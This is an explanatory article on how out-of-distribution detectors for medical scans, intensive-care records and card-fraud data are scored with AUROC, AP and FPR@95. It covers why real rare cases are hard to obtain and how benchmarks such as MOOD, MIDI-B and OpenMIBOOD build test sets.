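# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors when real sensitive data is scarce: constructed datasets and shared challenges

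## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Developers train a machine-learning model on a set of examples and usually measure its accuracy on more examples of the same kind. In use, the model also receives other kinds of input, such as a scan from a new machine, a disease absent from the training data, or an image of the wrong body part. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that flags such inputs. The name comes from statistics, which treats the training examples as a sample from a probability distribution. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD.

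A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a detector. For *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for medical images, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name the surgical instrument visible in frames from human gallbladder operations. When the classifier answered "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on frames like those it was trained on, but 94% on frames from robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which featured other instruments.

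### From a scan to a flag

Suppose a hospital has several hundred MRI scans of healthy brains and wants to detect scans that show anything else. One common design uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each scan into a short code and rebuilds the scan from that code. Training adjusts the network until its rebuilt scans closely match the healthy originals. The training scans contained no tumours, so the network should rebuild a tumour badly. To score a scan, the detector subtracts the rebuilt version from the original, averages the differences over the whole image and rescales the average to between 0 and 1. A higher score means a more unusual scan.

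Other detectors measure how far a scan lies from the training scans in a space of features computed by a network, or directly estimate how probable the scan is under the training distribution. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, review all of these designs and note a known weakness in each. Autoencoders and related networks, for example, sometimes reconstruct the abnormal region faithfully, so the scan gets a low score and the detector misses it.

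A score becomes a decision through a threshold. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of the field, write the rule as follows, where s(x) is the score of input x and τ is the threshold:

G(x) = 1 if s(x) > τ, and G(x) = 0 if s(x) ≤ τ.

A value of 1 is a flag. Lowering τ catches more of the unusual scans and also flags more of the healthy ones.

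### Two jobs for the same program

The hospital might want its detector for either of two purposes. It may already run another model, such as one that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and want to stop that model from receiving scans it cannot handle. Or it may have no other model and want the detector to draw a radiologist's attention to an abnormal brain. *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022), the report of a competition for detectors on medical scans, gives both as reasons for its work. To support the second, it cites an experiment in which trained radiologists assessing lung nodules overlooked a picture of a gorilla inserted into the scan. *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models* (2024) also treats an OOD scan as either a threat to a system's reliability or a possible sign of disease.

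Hong and colleagues treat disease detection as a task in itself and OOD detection as a support for another model. Their survey excludes disease detection, even when researchers call it OOD detection. Abdi and colleagues do use the term for disease detection, presenting OOD detection as a way to identify pathological cases that are too rare for ordinary supervised training.

The distinction matters for testing because the same scan can need opposite labels. The abdominal CT scans in the MOOD competition came from people aged 50 or over who were due for a screening colonoscopy, so some may contain polyps. The organisers labelled polyps as normal because the training scans could contain them too. This label is right for a detector protecting a model trained on those scans, but it would be wrong for a tool meant to help a radiologist find polyps. A detector could score perfectly on this test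 without ever flagging a polyp. Conversely, a healthy brain scanned with an unfamiliar machine setting may well cause an Alzheimer's classifier to fail, so a detector protecting that classifier should perhaps flag the scan. A radiologist looking for disease would count that flag as a false alarm.

The right test for a detector that guards another model depends on that model's task. Gutbrod and colleagues included frames with surgical smoke as one of their shifted datasets and found moderate smoke hard to detect, partly because it often drifted through parts of the image with no instrument in them. They expect smoke would matter more to a model that recognises organs.

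### Kinds of shift

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, calls test data OOD whenever the joint distribution of the input X and its label Y differs from that of the training data. In covariate shift, the distribution of X changes but P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Semantic shift is a change in the labels themselves, most often the addition of a class that the training data lacked. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) illustrates both with chest CT as the training data. Chest scans from different scanners are a covariate shift, and head scans are a semantic shift.

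Researchers also classify OOD inputs as near-OOD or far-OOD, depending on how closely they resemble the training data. For a model trained on brain MRI of healthy people and Alzheimer's patients, Gutbrod and colleagues count brain MRI showing stroke lesions or large tumours as near-OOD and MRI of the heart or abdomen as far-OOD.

Near-OOD cases are usually harder to detect. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained chest X-ray models on ten lung conditions and held back four other findings, including an enlarged heart, to serve as unseen diseases. Many detectors performed adequately on unrelated pictures and incorrectly taken X-rays, but none did significantly better than guessing on the unseen diseases. Near-OOD cases are not always harder, though. One version of the detector that Abdi and colleagues propose separated far-OOD cases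 better than near-OOD ones on average, but the reverse was true on a COVID-19 X-ray dataset.

Papers disagree about how to categorize a change of imaging modality, the physical method that produces the image. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, give the example of a model that diagnoses lung opacity from X-rays and receives a CT scan by mistake. They call this covariate shift, because the diagnosis is still lung opacity. Hong and colleagues consider nearly the same example and object that this label groups the CT scan with an X-ray of poor contrast. The model may still give a correct answer on the X-ray, but its answer on the CT scan is meaningless. They therefore define a separate "contextual shift" for a change of modality or body area. Abdi and colleagues count a change of modality as far-OOD. For a classifier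 trained on T1-weighted brain MRI, Gutbrod and colleagues count T2-weighted MRI, which gives tissues a different brightness, as covariate shift. They count CT of the same patients as near-OOD, because the classifier depends on brain shrinkage, which shows less clearly on CT.

The disagreement is over whether the label or the model's ability to handle the input should determine what counts as out-of-distribution. The second criterion seems more useful for a detector that guards a model, since the hospital needs to know when to distrust the model's answer. Its drawback is that somebody must judge, for each model, how much change is too much.

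Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. *COOkeD* (2025) treats covariate-shifted inputs as ID, arguing that a good classifier should handle them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that such shifts range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a model should not be expected to cope with those artefacts. Gutbrod and colleagues add that medical training data is often too limited for a model to become robust to every scanner, so detection is the more realistic aim.

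### Scoring ten scans

The table below shows an invented test of the brain-scan detector. It lists ten scans from highest score to lowest. Four are OOD and six are ID, and for the moment scan D, a healthy brain in T2-weighted MRI, counts as ID. The last three columns give the results for each row when the threshold is just below it, so the detector flags that scan and every scan above it. Recall is the share of all OOD scans that the detector flags, precision is the share of flagged scans that are OOD, and the false positive rate is the share of ID scans that it wrongly flags.

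| Scan | Content | Score | Label | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Missing slices | 0.97 | OOD | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | Large tumour | 0.91 | OOD | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| C | Heavy blurring | 0.84 | OOD | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| D | Healthy, T2-weighted | 0.62 | ID | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| E | Healthy | 0.55 | ID | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| F | Healthy | 0.47 | ID | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
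| G | Small lesion | 0.41 | OOD | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| H | Healthy | 0.30 | ID | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| I | Healthy | 0.22 | ID | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| J | Healthy | 0.08 | ID | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and **AUROC** is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD scan scores higher than a randomly chosen ID scan, with ties counted as half. Four OOD and six ID scans make 24 pairs. Scans A, B and C each score higher than all six ID scans, and G scores higher than only H, I and J, so the detector orders 21 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. A detector that assigned scores at random would average 0.5.

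**Average precision (AP)** is the main measure in the MOOD competition. Zimmerer and colleagues define it as

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ,

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the n-th threshold and the sum runs over all thresholds. Only rows where recall rises contribute, which here means the four OOD scans. Each raises recall by 0.25, so AP = 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.57), or about 0.89. Unlike AUROC, AP also changes with the proportion of OOD cases in the test set.

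**FPR@95** is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD cases. With four OOD scans, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold must be below G's score of 0.41. At that threshold the detector also flags D, E and F, three of the six ID scans, so FPR@95 is 50%. A radiologist relying on this detector would read seven scans to find the four abnormal ones. The small lesion in scan G worsens FPR@95 far more than it worsens AUROC or AP.

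Many papers compute FPR@95 the other way round. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID cases, then report the share of OOD cases it also accepts. In the toy list, accepting at least 95% of the six ID scans means accepting all of them, which puts the threshold at 0.62. The only OOD scan the detector then accepts is G, so FPR@95 is 25% instead of 50%.

Zimmerer and colleagues fix the share of anomalies caught. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, fix the share of ID inputs accepted, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Gutbrod and colleagues name OOD as the positive class but define FPR@95 by the ID cases, so even a paper's stated positive class may not show which version it uses. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), studies cite one another's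 figures while switching between the two versions without saying so. Readers therefore need to check which class the 95% refers to before comparing two FPR@95 values. AP and the closely related area under the precision-recall curve also depend on which class is treated as positive, but AUROC is the same either way, provided the scores are reversed along with the classes.

None of these figures shows how a detector will behave at the single threshold a hospital must choose in advance. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested a detector called ODIN on a model trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ID images, ODIN missed about 4% of the images in one OOD dataset and 51% in another, a collection of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was nevertheless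 close to 90%. They recommend choosing the threshold on ID data, or on OOD data kept out of the final test, and using the same threshold for every OOD dataset.

### What a test needs

Evaluating a detector requires ID cases, OOD cases and labels that reliably distinguish them. OOD cases are often the hardest to find. Cao and colleagues, for instance, did not test detection of unseen diseases in their tissue slides because they lacked suitable data.

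Labels can be wrong even when real cases are available. For the naturally occurring anomalies in the MOOD test set, at least two people checked each case several times and agreed on the label. Zimmerer and colleagues still warn that a radiologist may have overlooked an abnormality in a scan that then entered the training data as normal. In a small test, one wrong label can change the scores noticeably. Suppose scan D is relabelled as OOD because its reader missed a lesion. AUROC rises from 0.875 to 0.92, AP rises from 0.89 to 0.94 and FPR@95 falls from 50% to 40%, although the detector has not changed. The scores would change by the same amounts if the evaluator instead decided to count T2-weighted scans as OOD.

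Comparing detectors fairly also requires testing them on the same cases with the same labels. In a shared challenge, organisers score many teams' methods on the same data under the same rules. One example is MOOD, whose organisers call OOD cases "anomalous" or "abnormal". Teams submitted their software, and the organisers ran it on a hidden test set, meaning scans that participants never saw. If the teams had known which anomalies to expect, they could have collected examples elsewhere and trained an ordinary classifier to recognise them. That classifier might have ranked first in the challenge but failed on unfamiliar conditions in a clinic.

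## Why real cases are hard to obtain in sensitive domains

An evaluator who wants real OOD cases faces five obstacles. The cases are rare, and privacy law limits who may see them. Experts have to label them, which takes time and produces mistakes. Publishing them reveals the test's contents to developers, and some, such as records of successful fraud, could help offenders. Several obstacles often affect the same dataset, but they need separate remedies. For example, removing patients' names from a hospital's scans does not make scans of rare diseases more common.

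### Rarity

Suppose an evaluator wants 100 scans showing a condition that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 scans. The expected number of scans to screen is

N = k / (p × s),

where k is the number of cases wanted, p is the prevalence of the condition and s is the share of cases that the reader recognises. If the reader misses nothing, N is 100 / 0.001, or 100,000 scans. At five minutes each, that takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. If the reader misses one case in five, N rises to 125,000 scans and the work to about 10,400 hours. These are averages. Even with a perfect reader, an evaluator who wants a 95% chance of finding 100 cases should plan for about 118,000 scans.

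Settling for fewer cases makes the measured detection rate less precise. If a detector catches 80% of cases overall, a test with 100 cases will usually give a figure between 72% and 88%, while a test with 20 could easily give anything from 60% to 95%.

A hospital can find cases with less work by searching its written reports or diagnosis codes instead of rereading scans. This search finds only conditions that somebody noticed and named, so the test set will over-represent obvious cases. It helps least with unexpected findings, which are a large part of why a detector is needed.

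Collecting 100 cases of one condition also covers only one kind of OOD input. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, accept that nobody can test a detector on every possible input, so they recommend testing it on groups of patients that a hospital could plausibly meet. They look for those groups in data the hospital already holds. They use the example of a model for an Amsterdam intensive care unit that predicts whether a patient will die or return to intensive care after discharge. For one test, they trained detectors on records from patients' last day in the unit and treated patients who were still days away from discharge as OOD, because the unit had many such patients. One detector, which estimates how probable each record is, identified patients four to five days from discharge almost perfectly.

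When a hospital has too few excluded patients, Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest leaving a group out of the training data and treating it as OOD. The evaluator must then train a new detector for each group. These cases are real and easy to obtain, but the hospital must already know a group well enough to define it, so they are weaker evidence of how a detector would handle a disease that nobody has seen before. The team, based in Amsterdam, could partly check this because it also had records of COVID-19 patients. One detector reached an AUROC above 0.90 on these patients, while three others only exceeded 0.70.

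Some in-distribution (ID) cases are also rare. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a detector may flag patients from a class with few training examples, although those patients belong to the training distribution. Measuring how often this happens requires many such patients, who are hard to find because the class is rare.

### Confidentiality

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how health-care providers, insurers and their contractors use identifiable health information. Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two ways to de-identify such data. Under "Safe Harbor", the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not know of any way the remaining information could identify someone. Under "Expert Determination", a qualified expert judges that the risk of identification is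 very small and documents the reasons. The rule no longer restricts data de-identified in either way. HHS says that a small risk of identification remains and that the data may become less useful.

Safe Harbor removes some of the information that an OOD test needs. It removes every part of a date except the year, so an evaluator cannot check whether a detector responded to a software update in April. It also removes device serial numbers, which could show that two scans came from different machines, and merges everyone aged 90 or over into one group. Unusual patients are also harder to protect. Safe Harbor allows the year and the state to remain, and if a patient has a very rare disease, these may be enough to identify them. A hospital that knows this cannot use Safe Harbor for that patient. Expert Determination may preserve more detail, since the expert considers what a particular recipient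 could do with the data, but the hospital has to find and pay the expert.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify people. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research under a law with suitable safeguards. The GDPR has no list of identifiers whose removal is enough to make data anonymous. Data is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. If a hospital replaces names with codes, the data is "pseudonymised" and remains personal data for anyone who can reverse the codes. A dataset that satisfies Safe Harbor may therefore still be personal data in Europe.

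Consent works best when researchers ask for it before they collect the data. The abdominal CT scans in the MOOD competition came from a study at 15 clinical sites in 2005 and 2006, and every participant consented in writing, according to the organisers' plan for a later edition, *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024* (Zimmerer, Köhler and colleagues, 2024). An evaluator who finds a rare case in an old archive may have to trace a patient who has moved or died. If the archive holds only ten such cases, each refusal removes a tenth of the test set. Restrictions can still apply after participants consent and the data is made public. Anyone who downloads the brain scans used in MOOD must promise not to try to identify the participants, because combining some of the project's restricted data, which is held separately, might make that possible.

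A newer European law, the European Health Data Space (EHDS) Regulation, sets up a common procedure for secondary use of health records, meaning use for purposes such as research instead of the patient's own care. It took effect in March 2025, but the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* says secondary use will start in March 2029 for most kinds of data and in March 2031 for the rest, including genomic data. Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025), a law firm's guide, also places clinical-trial data in the later group. The Commission's 2031 date for medical images is for exchanging them between countries to treat patients.

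Another law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*, lists testing algorithms among the permitted purposes. An evaluator will need a permit from a health data access body and will have to work in a secure computing environment. The European Commission states that nobody may download personal data from that environment, and that users may see pseudonymised records only if anonymised ones are insufficient for their purpose. Patients may opt out, although authorities can still use their data for certain public-interest purposes.

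These rules should make rare cases easier to find, because an evaluator could search in several countries. They will not produce a public test set of patient records, so the evaluator will have to run the detector where the data is held, as with the other methods that keep confidential data in place. Opt-outs could also bias the sample, for instance if people with stigmatised conditions use them more often.

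### What anonymising cost a fraud dataset

Banks have the same problem with payment records. One of the most widely used public datasets of card fraud comes from the payment company Worldline and the Machine Learning Group of the Université libre de Bruxelles. It contains 284,807 transactions that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492, about 1 in 580, were fraudulent. Researchers often use it to test anomaly detectors, treating the frauds as the anomalies.

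To protect confidentiality, the publishers released only two variables in their original form, each transaction's amount and the time since the first transaction. They replaced the others with 28 numbers computed by principal component analysis. This method forms weighted sums of the original variables, with the first sum capturing as much of the variation in the data as possible and each later sum capturing as much as possible of what is left. They did not release the weights or the names of the original variables.

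An evaluator can still compare detectors on this data. If the analysis keeps every component, it only rotates the data, so the distance between any two transactions stays the same. Detectors that rely on distance would then work as well as they would on the original data, but outsiders cannot tell whether the publishers dropped some components.

Other tests are no longer possible. Outsiders cannot tell whether a flagged transaction was unusual because of the shop, the country or the card's recent history. Nobody can construct a plausible new fraud, such as a purchase abroad ten minutes after one at home, because no column is known to represent the country. Another bank cannot run the trained detector on its own transactions without the weights. Researchers also cannot use two days of data to test how well a detector works when fraudsters change their methods over several months.

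### Testing de-identification with invented identifiers

Hospitals need software to remove identifiers from large archives, and testing it is hard for the same reason as testing an OOD detector. A proper test needs files that still contain identifiers, which hospitals cannot publish. In 2024 the US National Cancer Institute and its partners ran a competition, the Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark (MIDI-B), that used invented identifiers instead. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition.

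The organisers started from scans in a public archive whose curators had already removed the real identifiers. They then used hand-written rules to insert false names, addresses, dates and numbers, imitating leaks the curators had met in their daily work (Rutherford, Nolan and colleagues, 2025, *Medical Image De-Identification Resources*). They put some in the fields that accompany each image, including free-text notes and fields that only one manufacturer uses, and others in the image itself as visible text. Because they had inserted every identifier themselves, they could write an answer key listing what software should remove, change or keep.

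Participants in the MIDI-B Challenge could practise on scans from 216 patients, and the final test used scans from another 322. According to Jiang, Xie and Wan (2025), in *A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge*, ten of the 22 registered teams finished. Their scores, measured as the percentage of required actions the software performed correctly, ranged from 97.91% to 99.93%.

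These percentages overstate how well the teams performed. The answer key contained 581,265 actions, most of which checked that software had left harmless information alone. Only 15 concerned identifiers visible in the image, and the winning team failed 11 of them but still scored 99.93%. When Pei and colleagues weighted the ten types of action equally, the winner's score fell to 92.39%, which would have put it eighth. They acknowledge that the original score gave visible text far too little weight, and that 15 cases are too few for firm conclusions. The evidence from text fields is stronger. Jiang and colleagues came second with 99.92% but failed 326 (5.6%) of the 5,816 actions that required removing identifying text. A hospital could not release scans based on that score without further checks.

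Removing too much information is also a problem, especially for an OOD test. One description of a breast scan contained the word "mass" and an invented number in the format of a US social security number. A participant's software deleted "mass" and left the number. An evaluator searching the cleaned archive for abnormal scans would have missed this one. Another participant's software altered the image in 864 of 29,471 places where it should have changed nothing. If such errors are more common in one hospital's scans than in another's, a detector might flag scans because of the errors rather than because of disease.

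Invented identifiers also limit what the competition can show. Rutherford and colleagues write that they put transparency ahead of realism and that some manufacturers' fields may be underrepresented. Their rules reproduce leaks that curators already knew about, so the results reveal little about how software handles unfamiliar leaks.

### Labelling

Even an evaluator with full access to an archive has to find out which scans are abnormal. The earlier estimate of five minutes per scan assumed one reader. Having a second person read all 100,000 scans doubles the work to about 16,700 hours, and a third person must settle the disagreements.

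Reading errors matter more when abnormal scans are rare. Suppose a reader examines 100,000 scans, correctly flags 100 as abnormal, and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the normal ones. This produces about 100 false cases, so half of the supposed OOD cases are wrong. The evaluator can correct this with little work by having a specialist review the 200 flagged scans, or by checking them against a biopsy or later examinations. Finding the abnormalities that the reader missed takes much more work, because they could be in any of the other 99,800 scans.

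Missed abnormalities end up among the in-distribution cases. The *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024* acknowledges this risk in its own scans but does not expect it to affect the results much, because the test set is large and most of its anomalies are artificial and would rarely resemble a missed real one.

When a test uses only natural anomalies, abnormalities missed during labelling can greatly distort the results. Suppose a test set has 100 scans labelled OOD and 1,000 labelled normal, but 20 of the "normal" scans contain a missed abnormality. An ideal detector would rank all 120 abnormal scans above the rest, in random order among themselves. Its AUROC would still be 0.99, but its AP would drop to about 0.84 because the 20 correct flags would count as false alarms. A worse detector that ranked the 100 labelled scans highest but missed the same 20 abnormalities as the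 radiologist would score 1.0 on both measures.

One way to reduce the experts' work is to run the detector first and ask them to examine only the highest-scoring cases. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest this as a way to see whether a detector reacts to clinically meaningful features. It can also provide an estimate of precision, but not recall, since nobody examines the low-scoring cases. Another detector will also produce a different list to check.

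### Disclosure

Even if an evaluator overcomes all of these problems and publishes the test set, the set may soon lose its value because developers can train for the anomalies in it. This happens with artificial anomalies as well as real ones, so patient consent does not prevent it.

*Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, whose own method came second in MOOD in 2022, argues that most of MOOD's anomalies came from known types of image alteration and that competitors could design their methods around them. The researchers rebuilt the winning method and tested it on their own collection of CT scans, where its AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. This shows that the winning method's performance in MOOD did not carry over to other kinds of shift. It is weaker evidence that prior knowledge of the anomalies was the cause, since the new test contained different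 anomalies and its designers were promoting a rival method. The MOOD organisers withhold most details of their test set, partly because the underlying scans are public.

Developers can also learn about a test gradually by adjusting their software after each score. During the month of practice in MIDI-B, 17 people made 108 submissions. Many teams identified names and numbers with hand-written text patterns and had to adjust these to the practice data, so Pei and colleagues suspected that the patterns might not work well elsewhere. Each team could submit only once in the final test. The organisers have since published the scans and the answer key. Developers can now use them to find faults in their software, but a high score on those scans means less than it did in 2024.

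### Harm from release

Some data would be dangerous to publish even if it identified nobody and gave competitors no advantage. Card-fraud records with clearly described variables could show offenders which amounts and shops had escaped notice. Offenders could also use the records to train a copy of the bank's detector and test new frauds on it. The transformed variables in the card-fraud dataset make this harder, which protects the bank but also hinders evaluators.

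A recording of a real network intrusion may contain working attack code, as well as users' passwords and messages. Removing the victims' names does not disable the code. Waiting until the affected software has been repaired reduces the danger, but attackers may have moved on to other methods by then. Researchers can instead attack an isolated network built for the purpose, where scripts or a few volunteers generate the ordinary traffic. If that traffic is more regular than a real company's, the attacks will be easier to detect.

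Companies that operate language models face a similar choice when they test filters for misuse. A real request for help making a weapon may include private details or wording that gets past other models' safeguards. The company can write its own examples, but these will reflect what its staff imagine people might ask. Or it can let only vetted researchers test on the real requests, but then other researchers cannot check the results.

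### Remedies for each cause

| Cause | Remedies that remain open |
|---|---|
| Rarity | Combine cases from several institutions; treat excluded or withheld groups as OOD; repurpose other datasets; make synthetic anomalies |
| Confidentiality | Obtain consent; de-identify the data; insert invented details into cleaned records; run the detector where the data is held |
| Labelling | Have specialists review suspected cases; confirm them by biopsy or follow-up; make synthetic anomalies with known labels |
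| Disclosure | Keep the test set hidden; limit the number of submissions; use new anomalies in each round |
| Harm from release | Stage attacks on an isolated network; transform the variables; admit only vetted researchers; let the data holder run the test |

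## Assembling a test set from existing public data

An evaluator who cannot collect rare cases can often build a test set from public data released for other purposes. One dataset serves as the in-distribution (ID) data. The evaluator trains the detector on most of it and tests it on the rest, together with cases that count as out-of-distribution (OOD). The OOD cases can come from an unrelated dataset, from a related one that shows another disease or organ, or from a group of cases removed from the training data.

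The more closely the OOD cases resemble the ID cases, the fewer explanations there are for a detector's good score. A photograph of a dog differs from a chest X-ray in almost everything. A tumour scan from another hospital differs from the training scans in scanner, software and patients as well as disease. A group of cases from the same hospital may differ in only one recorded respect.

### Pairing the training data with an unrelated dataset

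The simplest design treats cases from a different dataset as OOD, so they need no extra labelling and are plentiful. Cao and colleagues used this design in 2020, in one of the first benchmarks to compare detectors on several kinds of medical image. They defined three kinds of input that a detector should reject: those unrelated to the model's task, those prepared incorrectly, and those missing from the training data because of how it was selected, such as images of an unseen disease. For the first, they gave their models handwritten digits, small everyday photographs and random noise, and gave the chest X-ray models X-rays of other parts of the skeleton. For the second, they gave a model of frontal chest X-rays side views and X-rays of children.

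Their tuning procedure is still worth copying. Developers often tune a detector on OOD examples. Cao and colleagues thought taking those examples from the same dataset as the test cases was too optimistic, because a hospital cannot know which unusual inputs it will receive. In the chest X-ray test of unrelated inputs, they divided the OOD data into 14 parts, drew three at random for tuning and tested on the other 11. The most accurate detector on average was a simple classifier that learned to separate ID from OOD examples using the diagnostic model's internal features. Cao and colleagues suspect it did well because the tuning examples were so varied.

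Gutbrod and colleagues later objected that everyday photographs have little relevance in medicine, and that most of these tests used a single OOD dataset.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) applied the same design to health records in *Unmasking the Chameleons*. They compared detectors on two public collections of intensive care records, eICU (54,826 patients) and MIMIC-IV (18,180 patients), training on one and treating the other as OOD. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 1.00 with eICU as the training data and 0.998 with MIMIC-IV. The researchers concluded that the problem appears nearly solved for OOD cases far from the training data.

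A test this easy is mainly useful for rejecting broken detectors. One common method, maximum softmax probability (MSP), treats a low top-class probability as a sign of an unusual input. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues applied it to a simple neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, its AUROC was 0.13. Like the surgical classifier described earlier, the network was more confident about unfamiliar cases than about cases like those it was trained on, so the detector mostly flagged familiar patients. A pass is harder to interpret, because the detector may have responded to any of the many differences between the two collections.

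### Using related datasets: OpenMIBOOD

A more realistic test takes its OOD cases from the same branch of medicine as the training data, but each case shows a disease, organ, instrument or type of image that the training data lacks. *OpenMIBOOD* is the largest example so far for medical images. It combines 14 public datasets into three benchmarks, each named after the dataset that supplies its training data. For each benchmark, Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier and tested detectors on three kinds of shifted data.

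| Benchmark | Classifier's task | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Distinguish dividing cells, lookalikes and other tissue in slides of one cancer | The same cancer on two other scanners | Six other cancers, some from dogs | Cervical cells; breast cells from needle samples |
| PhaKIR | Name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Medium or heavy smoke | Gallbladder surgery with other instruments; bowel surgery; robotic kidney surgery in pigs | Bowel polyps; eye surgery |
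| OASIS-3 | Distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in T1-weighted brain MRI | T2-weighted MRI; one withheld scanner | Stroke; large brain tumours; brain CT | Heart MRI; abdominal MRI |

At least eight of the 14 datasets came from earlier challenges on other tasks, such as counting dividing cells or outlining tumours. Their organisers had already paid experts to annotate the images, and those annotations made several of the tests possible. For example, Gutbrod and colleagues used the instrument labels in the Cholec80 gallbladder videos to keep only frames with instruments that don't appear in PhaKIR. They also had to adapt the data from MIDOG, whose organisers had marked dividing cells and lookalikes for a detection task. The team cut out a small square around each one and took further squares from nearby tissue to make a third class.

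The team split the ID data by slide for MIDOG (40 for training, five for validation and five for testing) and by operation for PhaKIR (four, one and one). They split the OASIS-3 scans at random, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. They also split every OOD dataset into a validation part, often 10%, and a test part.

Splitting data by slide or operation keeps nearly identical images from appearing in both the training and test sets, but it can leave very few independent ID cases. All 427 ID test frames in PhaKIR came from one operation, according to Gutbrod and colleagues, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a detector would raise false alarms in other ordinary operations. The shifted datasets averaged 25,350 test frames each. At that ratio, random scores would give an average precision (AP) of about 0.98, which is one reason the team ranked detectors by AUROC.

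They tested 24 post-hoc detectors, which work on a finished classifier without retraining it. The table gives the AUROC of seven of them on near-OOD data. The last column gives the average FPR@95, using the version that accepts 95% of ID cases.

| Method | What the score measures | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | Distance from the training data, over many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 12% |
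| ViM | Features that rarely vary in training, plus class scores | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 49% |
| Residual | Features that rarely vary in training | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 50% |
| MDS | Distance from the training data, in one late layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 51% |
| KNN | Distance to the nearest training cases | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 63% |
| MSP | The classifier's confidence | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 92% |
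| DICE | Class scores after removing weak connections | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 93% |

MDS and MDSEns both use the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where f is the vector of features that the network computes for a case, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those features among training cases of one class. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in a direction where the training cases hardly vary. MDS measures the distance in the layer just before the classifier's output. MDSEns measures it in every intermediate layer as well and forms a weighted sum.

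Far-OOD data was not always easier to detect. In PhaKIR, ViM's AUROC fell from 0.81 on unfamiliar instruments to 0.55 on polyps and eye surgery, and the scores for Residual and MDS fell almost as much.

These methods also ranked differently on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Methods that measure features did better on medical images, while those that rely on class probabilities did better on photographs. ViM came closest to working on both, with an AUROC of 0.72 on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, so the training cases form tighter clusters, but they did not test this. In 2020, Cao and colleagues had similarly found that their best methods were almost the reverse of those in a 2018 comparison on photographs, although they used the same code for the methods that both studies covered.

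An evaluator therefore should not choose a detector for medical images from a ranking on photographs. It is less certain that MDSEns is the right choice instead, because it chooses its layer weights using validation data that contains OOD examples, and in OpenMIBOOD those examples came from the same datasets as the test cases. Cao and colleagues had called this arrangement too optimistic. Gutbrod and colleagues also mark the MDSEns scores as potentially misleading, for a different reason.

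### When the source gives the answer away

In MIDOG, one near-OOD group, domain 5, shows a different cancer from the training slides but comes from the same institute, scanner and staining procedure. Another, domain 6a, shows a cancer from another species and comes from a different institute and scanner. MDSEns separated domain 6a from the training data almost perfectly but did much worse on domain 5. Its early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, which change with the scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of its success came from detecting covariate shift.

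Domain 5 represents the situation of a hospital that meets an unfamiliar tumour on its own scanner. The test that combines a new disease, species and scanner overestimates how well a detector would work at that hospital, even though the test looks harder.

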